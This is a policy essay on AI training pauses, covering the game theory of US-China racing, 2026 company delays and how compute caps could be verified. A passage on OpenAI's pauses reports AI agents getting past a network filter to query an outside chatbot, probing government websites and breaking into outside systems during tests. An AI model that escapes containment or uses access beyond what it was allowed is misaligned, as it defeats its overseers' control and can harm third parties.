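Ordinary computers could become a problem during a pause that long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the *AI 2040* proposal, known as Plan A, leaves open two responses if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level: tradable limits on production, or chips redesigned so that nobody could use them to train AI. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware and no government can control them.

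### Deciding when a pause is over

Villasenor described a "What Next?" problem with a six-month moratorium. As it neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to drop it, and others to set different rules. Meanwhile, companies wouldn't be able to plan their hiring, research or products.

If a pause has a fixed end date, companies also know when the chips will become available and can prepare their largest runs for that day, whether or not the safety work is finished. A pause that ends only when developers meet a safety condition avoids this problem, but it may never end. Bostrom worries that a "de facto permaban" could happen without anyone intending it, because the people in charge at each new deadline might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more years.

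A limit could also collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the plan's prediction that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. The race would then resume, possibly with relations between countries worse than before. The longer the pause had lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be, because the overhang would have grown and nobody would be left to lift the limit in steps.

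The AI Futures Project's domestic proposal treats a full pause as a stopgap. Companies would then resume training but have to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research, and regulators would adjust those shares as they measured new models. The public would still have to argue about how fast to go, but those decisions would be made gradually instead of all at once. Regulators would need to measure capability well by the time the stopgap ended, which is a good reason to build that capacity before any pause begins.

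### Whether leaders or followers gain

Critics have argued both that compute limits would protect the leading AI companies and that they would hand the lead to others. Villasenor warned that a moratorium by the Federal Trade Commission, which is supposed to protect competition, would push companies to stop and restart "in lockstep". Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes pacing easier for companies to accept, but a smaller rival might take it as a promise that the ranking won't change. The suspicion that big companies would write the rules for themselves is a separate problem about who regulates.

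According to 80,000 Hours, every week that one company slows down alone, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

Followers may catch up more slowly than they expect, though, because they depend on the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. The second part dries up as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader stops, then:

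time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that borrows four-fifths of its progress has a u of 4, so it needs about 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan inferred the four-fifths from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so the formula shows what those estimates imply but doesn't test them. The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

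Under a fixed cap near the frontier, followers eventually reach the leader's level of compute, and newcomers can get there more cheaply each year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so the price of a given amount has fallen about 30% a year. If this continues, a run the size of Grok 4's, which cost around $500 million, would cost about $170 million three years later. Such a cap would make the market for frontier models less concentrated, unless compliance costs kept small companies out.

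A cap far below the frontier would probably protect incumbents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep selling models they had trained before it took effect, and a newcomer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could not match those models for some years. Separate ceilings based on each company's last model would also keep the leading companies ahead. So whether a limit protects incumbents depends mostly on how low it is and whom it exempts.

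### Why the temptation to cheat grows

The backlog of chips that makes the end of a freeze dangerous also makes it easier to break the freeze early. If a country's computing hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the share of the country's chips needed to reach that capability falls 7.5-fold a year. A secret training run that would have used a tenth of the chips at the start of the freeze would use about one in 4,200 after three years.

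Under a cap, honest developers also benefit from better methods, so a cheater gets ahead of them mainly by using more hardware. If everyone else has stopped frontier training altogether, the cheater gets ahead through both better methods and more hardware.

Gan calculates that when two countries pause, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After a year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its hardware has kept growing while the leader's models have not improved. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and restart.

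To see whether an agreement could survive this, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without being stopped. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches about 32%. But as the available time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance from falling, and eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth, after 18.9 months in his example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

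The dates mean little, because Gan invented the payoffs. He also assumes that catching up with the leader is valuable, even if it is brief. In his simulation, the cheating follower overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race to build the most advanced AI, because the leader restarts and moves faster. A government that understood this might see less reason to cheat, unless it could use a temporary lead for something like a cyberattack.

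The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Inspections that are good enough in the first year of a freeze may be too slow by the third, so Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the freeze goes on, ending it earlier, or adding other safeguards. A growth limit reduces the problem, because honest developers keep using more compute and a cheater has less unused hardware to get ahead with.

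## Rival companies and countries: who would stop first

Under every proposal to slow AI, as with Gan's two pausing countries, a company or government has to choose its speed without being sure what its rivals will do. Its best choice depends partly on how much it values winning a race that might end in disaster. That value also determines whether two rivals need punishments as well as good inspectors.

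### Two rivals and a dangerous race

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Winning is worth 10 points, tying 6 and losing 2. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both slow down, they tie and avoid the catastrophe. If either races, a catastrophe happens with probability p. A side that races against a rival that slows down therefore expects 10 × (1 − p) points, and two racers expect 6 × (1 − p) each. The table gives A's payoff first.

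| Choices | Payoffs if p is 20% | Payoffs if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A slows down, B races | 1.6, 8 | 1, 5 |
| A races, B slows down | 8, 1.6 | 5, 1 |
| Both race | 4.8, 4.8 | 3, 3 |

At a 20% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets 8 points by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4.8 points by racing and only 1.6 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 4.8 points each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if they both slowed down.

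At a 50% risk, the race becomes what game theorists call an assurance game. A still wants to race if B does, but if B slows down, A would rather slow down too, because a guaranteed 6 points is better than an even chance of 10. Both sides could then stay slow without the threat of punishment, but they could also keep racing forever because neither trusts the other to stop.

Each side would rather slow down with its rival once the risk exceeds 40%, where the racer's expected payoff falls to 6. This threshold rises with the value of winning, from about 14% if victory is worth 7 points to 70% if it is worth 20. Nobody can measure these values, so each side will act on what it believes about them.

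In the assurance game, verification can be enough if it makes A confident that B will slow down. With p at 50%, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if inspectors proved that B was keeping its word, so inspections only help if cheating has consequences. If B goes back to racing whenever it catches A in time, cheating stops being worthwhile once B's chance of catching A in time reaches 62.5%, because 0.625 × 4.8 + 0.375 × 8 = 6. Gan's payoffs also describe a prisoner's dilemma, but his threshold is only 32% because his cheater has less to gain and much more to lose.

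One unworried rival is enough to spoil an agreement. If rival A thinks the risk is 20% and rival B thinks it is 50%, A will race whatever B does, and B will race because it expects A to. Within one country, a law can prevent this by punishing any company that races, but no authority can punish both the United States and China.

The table makes the choice look starker than it is, since companies can slow down a little and see how others respond. A short delay risks little, and if a rival responds by delaying too, a longer delay becomes safer. Leading companies delayed some of their work several times in 2026, so there is now some evidence on whether they respond to each other this way.

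### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed parts of its work repeatedly in 2026, each time because of a problem with its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The company used the time to better isolate and more closely monitor its training systems. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, restarting it on 28 August. The new monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

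OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts how the company used its compute. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it imposed a narrower restriction, confining work on Astra, the model it suspected of having dangerous hacking skills, to more secure systems. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to others rose by 17.2%, taking up 85% of the freed capacity. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the work OpenAI analysed, and that the total in use fell by only about 2%.

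Restricting one model hardly reduced training at OpenAI, while the broader shutdown in July did reduce it. The chart cannot show how much either one slowed research, because an hour of training a weaker model may be worth less than an hour of training Astra. But OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, partly because it had more chips. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

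Anthropic did not match the pause at first. It said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of August it had paused some of its riskier training too, after finding that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

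OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and inference in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

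These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't rule out every voluntary delay. OpenAI twice held back its best models while rivals were free to continue. But it did so after its agents had escaped, when carrying on would have risked another break-in and a public scandal. Even a company that cared only about winning might pause to repair faulty containment. The pauses are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger it had only predicted, or stay stopped for a year.

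### Anthropic's promises and its delay

Anthropic once committed to pausing training on its own if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Anthropic rolled back the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

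An unconditional promise to slow down is valuable in an assurance game, because a rival who believes it will want to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race ahead instead. Anthropic's change makes sense if the company thought its competitors would take advantage of a pause, but it also gave them less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

In June, the company raised the possibility of a pause over recursive self-improvement, on the condition that several laboratories in several countries stop together. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of them would always refuse, but conditional promises can work. If two companies each promise to stop when the other does, and each can check, they have in effect agreed to stop. But the more companies and countries a promise has to include, the more likely it is that a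 single refusal will release everyone.

The July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, tried to deal with this by involving the American government. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, and much of the debate that followed was about when slowing down would be wise. Pachocki signed it, along with more than a thousand employees of leading companies. Axios wrote that the companies had joined forces to sign, but Anthropic said only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and an employee's signature does not bind the company. The letter is fairly good evidence that many people at rival companies would prefer slowing down together to racing, but weak evidence of what their employers would sacrifice, since a company gives up very little by asking for the option to slow down.

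In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators almost as much access as an employee has, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's plan. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, though, so it doesn't follow that the companies would match each other's delays.

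Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when it announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In its statement the same day, OpenAI also asked other laboratories for a commitment, but to the principle that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to lose control of it.

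Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. This weakens the delay as a signal to rivals as well as to the public. OpenAI cannot sensibly slow down in response to a delay when it has only its main competitor's word that the delay happened. An embedded evaluator could check the dates, and Amodei has argued that such evaluators would make promises about pacing verifiable.

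Anthropic's claim that it delayed training can be partly checked against the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, in which a false statement can bring legal penalties. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new frontier model, to guard against theft of the model's parameters. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, and accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the delay after listing, but it does not establish when training would otherwise have begun.

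Such delays may also stay short because, as Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus, pausing training could hold back revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay even if business is poor. If it released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old brought in less than a fifth of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic would avoid most of the resulting loss if its rivals paused too, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to.

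thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators by itself but will pace the frontier only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads it as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company can believe both of these things and still delay one model by six weeks, as long as it expects to keep up. It could not easily keep delaying.

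Investors also did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcome caution.

Even with the delay, Anthropic is moving fast. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would have brought about 1.8 times the progress of a year at the old speed. The delay applied only to pre-training the next model, so other work could continue.

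Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That would be the best example so far of a company giving up part of its lead for safety. But a company that delays only a release can keep using the model and working on its successor, so such a delay holds up customers' access more than it slows research.

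### How long a leader could wait

A company or country that is ahead can slow down alone until its rivals catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

The two figures measure different gaps, but they overlap because Chinese companies such as Moonshot make some of the strongest open models. Popular tests may understate the gap, since developers tune their models to do well on them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow it. If so, a Chinese company might catch up but find it much harder to pull ahead.

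How long a leader would stay ahead during a pause depends on how much followers borrow from it. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The table uses Gan's catch-up formula to calculate how long a follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped completely.

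| Lead when the leader stops | Follower borrows nothing | Follower borrows half its progress | Follower borrows four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16.6 months | 24 months |

Under these assumptions, the United States could stop for between four months and two years before China caught up. That partly covers the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research, but it would use up the country's entire lead. If someone stole the parameters of the best American model in the meantime, the United States would have less time. This is one reason security against theft matters to a slowdown, and it means Anthropic's stated reason for its delay is not only commercial.

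A single American company has less room to pause than the United States as a whole, because its closest competitors are other American companies only a few months behind it. If Anthropic paused alone, an American lead over China would not stop OpenAI from overtaking it. A domestic rule that bound both companies could therefore last longer than a pause by either one.

### Washington and Beijing

The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, President Trump rejected his request for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two weeks later, according to the Associated Press, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", though he also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

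In the payoff table, Trump's remark amounts to a belief that winning is worth far more than tying. Someone who believes this will want to race unless the risk of catastrophe is very high, even if he learns that China has slowed down. Better inspections would therefore not be enough to persuade him to slow down. He would have to become more worried about the risk or less convinced that there can be only one winner.

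China objected to Amodei for other reasons. In his essay, he had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and called for continued restrictions on selling China the best chips and chipmaking equipment. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a Cold War playbook for containing China. According to the Los Angeles Times, the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on setting up a system to manage AI's security risks. So at least some Chinese officials take the risks seriously, but these statements don't show whether China would slow down if the United States offered better terms.

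Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty by asking: if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The payoff table can make her question more precise. If a joint slowdown would keep China permanently behind, Beijing may value it at 4 points instead of 6. It would then want to race unless the risk exceeded 60%, compared with 40% before. But chip controls also make China less likely to win a race. If they cut the value of racing from 10 points to 5, the threshold would fall to 20%. Controls could therefore push China towards an agreement or away from one, depending on whether Beijing thinks it can make enough good chips of its own.

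Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute thanks to these controls, and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei would add stronger protection against the theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These policies would lengthen the period in which America could slow down alone. They would also give China more reason to see an American proposal for a joint slowdown as a way to keep it in second place.

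The two governments did agree to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned the next exchange for November at the latest. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, which could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, a real danger after Hugging Face. But the channel does not commit either country to slow down, and neither can use it to see what the other is training.

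### Pausing alone or together

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores, but a weak one to a pause that China verifiably keeps. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If so, his real objection is that nobody can arrange one. If not, the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely must be reason enough for him to reject a pause even without rivals, and thezvi finds no argument in the essay for that confidence.

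Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a ten-year delay by the United States and China, relies on this kind of pause. Because both countries would wait, neither would have to give up its lead to make time for safety research. The group also projects very fast economic growth during the delay. If that is right, each government loses much less by waiting, so a joint slowdown is worth more than the 6 points in the table and winning early is worth less by comparison. That would make an assurance game more likely.

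Neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project proposes a permanent halt, and both want the United States to seek coordination with China, so their positions are closer than the word "infeasible" suggests. They differ most over how much time safety work needs and how to get that time. Amodei would rely mainly on America's lead, lengthened by chip controls, and would seek an agreement with China as a later and harder step, while Plan A makes that agreement central.

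If a year or two of alignment research is enough, Amodei's approach might provide that time, although the catch-up figures suggest that this would use up America's whole lead. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years, the lead is far too short and a long slowdown needs China's participation. Plan A is therefore better if the safety work takes many years, but neither government has yet shown that it would accept the bargain, and Trump has said publicly that he wants to win.

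The two approaches may also conflict. Chip controls strengthen America's position while it has a lead, and it could offer to relax them in return for limits on Chinese training. But if America keeps the controls for years, China has a strong reason to develop its own supply of chips, and the offer will then be worth less.

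## How outsiders could check that a limit is kept

The United States and China are unlikely to slow down together unless each can check that the other is doing so. Villasenor wrote in 2023 that violations of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Inspectors can track nuclear weapons work because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few other uses, but data and computing power are easy to get and have many legitimate uses.

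This objection is much stronger against a low limit than a high one, because small training runs leave so little to see.

To verify a compute cap, outsiders need to check that nobody has trained a model with more than the permitted number of operations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term more broadly. It defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and applies it to safety tests and the uses of finished models as well as to training runs.

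### Why chips are easier to watch than research or data

Scher points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. They are expensive, use a lot of electricity and give off heat that their owner has to remove. By contrast, a new training method may fit into a few pages of code, and people can copy a dataset without leaving much trace.

Very few companies can make the best chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint by three Berkeley professors, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these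 chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

China has tried to bring the whole chip supply chain inside its borders. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still depends on foreign components. If more countries learned to make advanced chips, inspectors would have many more factories to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) also raises the speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that needs no giant factory. According to the paper, new chips are for now considerably easier to track than those already sold. The world already has about 20 million AI chips, so any agreement would begin with the harder task of tracking existing chips.

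### How many chips a violation takes

The time a training run needs follows from a simple division:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

Chips often wait for data or for one another during training, so the table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, which is 40% of its maximum.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
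|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

To break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 79,000 H100s, which would cost about $2.5 billion at 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 each. Few organisations can afford that, and outsiders would find a purchase that large hard to overlook.

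A thousand chips, which cost about $31 million, would pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Many companies could afford that, so inspectors would have to know about sites of that size all over the world. The draft treaty therefore backs up this cap by limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s.

Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them can do the same work. Inspectors would therefore count chips in H100-equivalents and would have to update the conversion with each new generation.

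### Chip registries

A registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Registering new chips is mostly an organisational task. The factory reports each chip, and every later owner has to account for it. If the system worked from the day an agreement began, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, because no new ones could go missing.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, but only if someone gathered them together, and they would then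 draw about 1,000 megawatts.

Fithian expects tax records to help. Chips are expensive and businesses can write them off against tax, so a company that hides them gives up a large saving. This is a good reason to expect ordinary firms to report their chips honestly, but it offers little assurance about a government running its own secret project.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location without entering the building. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area further. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, so the check would be worthless if someone extracted that key. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before rivals could rely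 on this method.

### Finding data centres

If some chips are missing from the registry, inspectors can look for the buildings that house them. Satellites are the most useful for a first search because inspectors can use them without permission from the country being searched. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large water-cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building.

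Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below. They stress that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from this study alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but nobody in the study was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone were, nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

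Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, but only if power companies help. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but not all the smaller ones as well.

Hidden chips are less of a problem under a high cap. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would have to stay hidden for almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with 100,000 for more than nine months. Either site could reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if regulators lower a limit to keep up with better training methods, finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail.

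Training a model of GPT-4's size within the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have taken about 3,300 H100s, too few for satellites to find reliably. This supports Villasenor's point about detection from a distance. But those chips would have cost around $100 million, and the companies likely to own that many were mostly well known, so an American inspector could have asked them.

### Inspecting declared sites

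Once a site is in the registry, inspectors can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Keeping inspectors on site permanently has a domestic precedent in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

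Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them. If they have no other way to find out, the crude solution is to have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the technical tools for checking their work are not ready. The data centres could run again once inspectors had better tools.

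Governments could enforce a pause with present methods, but they would lose much of the use of existing AI, which earlier parts of the case for a limit assumed people would keep. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI is more pessimistic. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology needed to be confident China had stopped does not exist today. He and David agree about the tools but differ over how far inspectors and satellites could make up for what the tools lack. That depends mostly on how much access China would allow.

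Inspectors could learn far more from a company's records than from counting its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and read-only access to their internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The companies already run most of the necessary monitoring systems. Inspectors with this access could probably enforce quite detailed rules, including limits on post-training, which they could not check by counting chips.

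Inspections would expose each country's most valuable secrets to the other's inspectors. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that more access gives more assurance but exposes more, while hiding sensitive details leaves doubts that opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. AI makes this trade-off worse, since software that helps inspectors find violations in records can also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. American companies that fear distillation and theft by Chinese rivals would find such inspections especially hard to accept.

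### Telling training from inference

Much technical research on verification aims to avoid that trade-off by finding ways to check what chips are doing without revealing everything about the work. In the simplest approach, a data centre logs every job and the chip-hours it used, and inspectors check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can test the log by running some of the recorded jobs again and comparing the results. If they check a random fraction q of the records, and n records are false, then:

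chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Checking a small sample of records can expose a large deception. If 1% of records are checked, the chance of catching at least one false record is 95% when there are 300 of them, but only 26% when there are 30. These figures assume that running a job again always exposes a false record. The second run also has to take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

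In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) apply similar bookkeeping to rules about how a company divides its compute. In their example, the share used for research to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version of their audit would not be reliable if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

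If the error is 6% of all compute, an audit could confirm that a company had made a cut as large as the one in the example, but it could not be used to enforce the AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies use at most 5% of their compute on capabilities, because the error is larger than 5%. For a cap on single training runs, the same error across a million H100s would leave 60,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 months or 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 hours.

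Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. In large training runs, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, whereas a page of text takes up a few thousand bytes. A slow connection can therefore carry a model's answers but not the traffic that efficient training requires. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

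A group of 128 H100s would need about 620 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. So a low cap would require much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest models well. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted connection might have to shrink over time. The restriction still lets a company use inference to produce training data, which matters more as reinforcement learning grows.

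A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, according to David, none of the technical tools is ready to deploy. A government planning a limit should therefore not count on having the device soon, although the estimate may still have been right about the engineering, since it didn't cover whether anyone would pay for the work.

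Outsiders could check a complete halt in training by verifying that chips only run approved models. To check a limit that allows some training, they would have to verify that the training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says the second task is arguably more demanding, and warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into verifying a halt.

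Her warning matters for OpenAI's original idea of a growth limit. Inspectors would have to measure each permitted run, including any reinforcement learning and earlier training that counts towards it. This makes a growth limit harder to check than a freeze, though it leaves a smaller backlog of chips. If researchers develop only tools for checking a freeze, governments may choose a freeze because it is the only limit they can verify.

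The *AI 2040* scenario allows time for this work. As Gan describes it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but do not pause frontier development until 2035. A government that wanted a limit next year would not have that time.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People involved in a project can reveal what satellites and chip counts cannot, such as a secret project's purpose or a false entry in a log. Villasenor treated whistleblowers as the exception to his argument, but the exception is large because a big training run needs engineers, technicians, suppliers and managers, any of whom might talk.

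Governments could set up channels for whistleblowers without waiting for new technology. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, protects them from retaliation and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in countries where speaking out is dangerous.

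Interviews also have precedents, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. The convention also lets a member country request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. The threat of an inspection may be enough to deter violations, or governments may find such inspections too provocative to request. The second explanation would be a problem for an AI treaty that relied on them.

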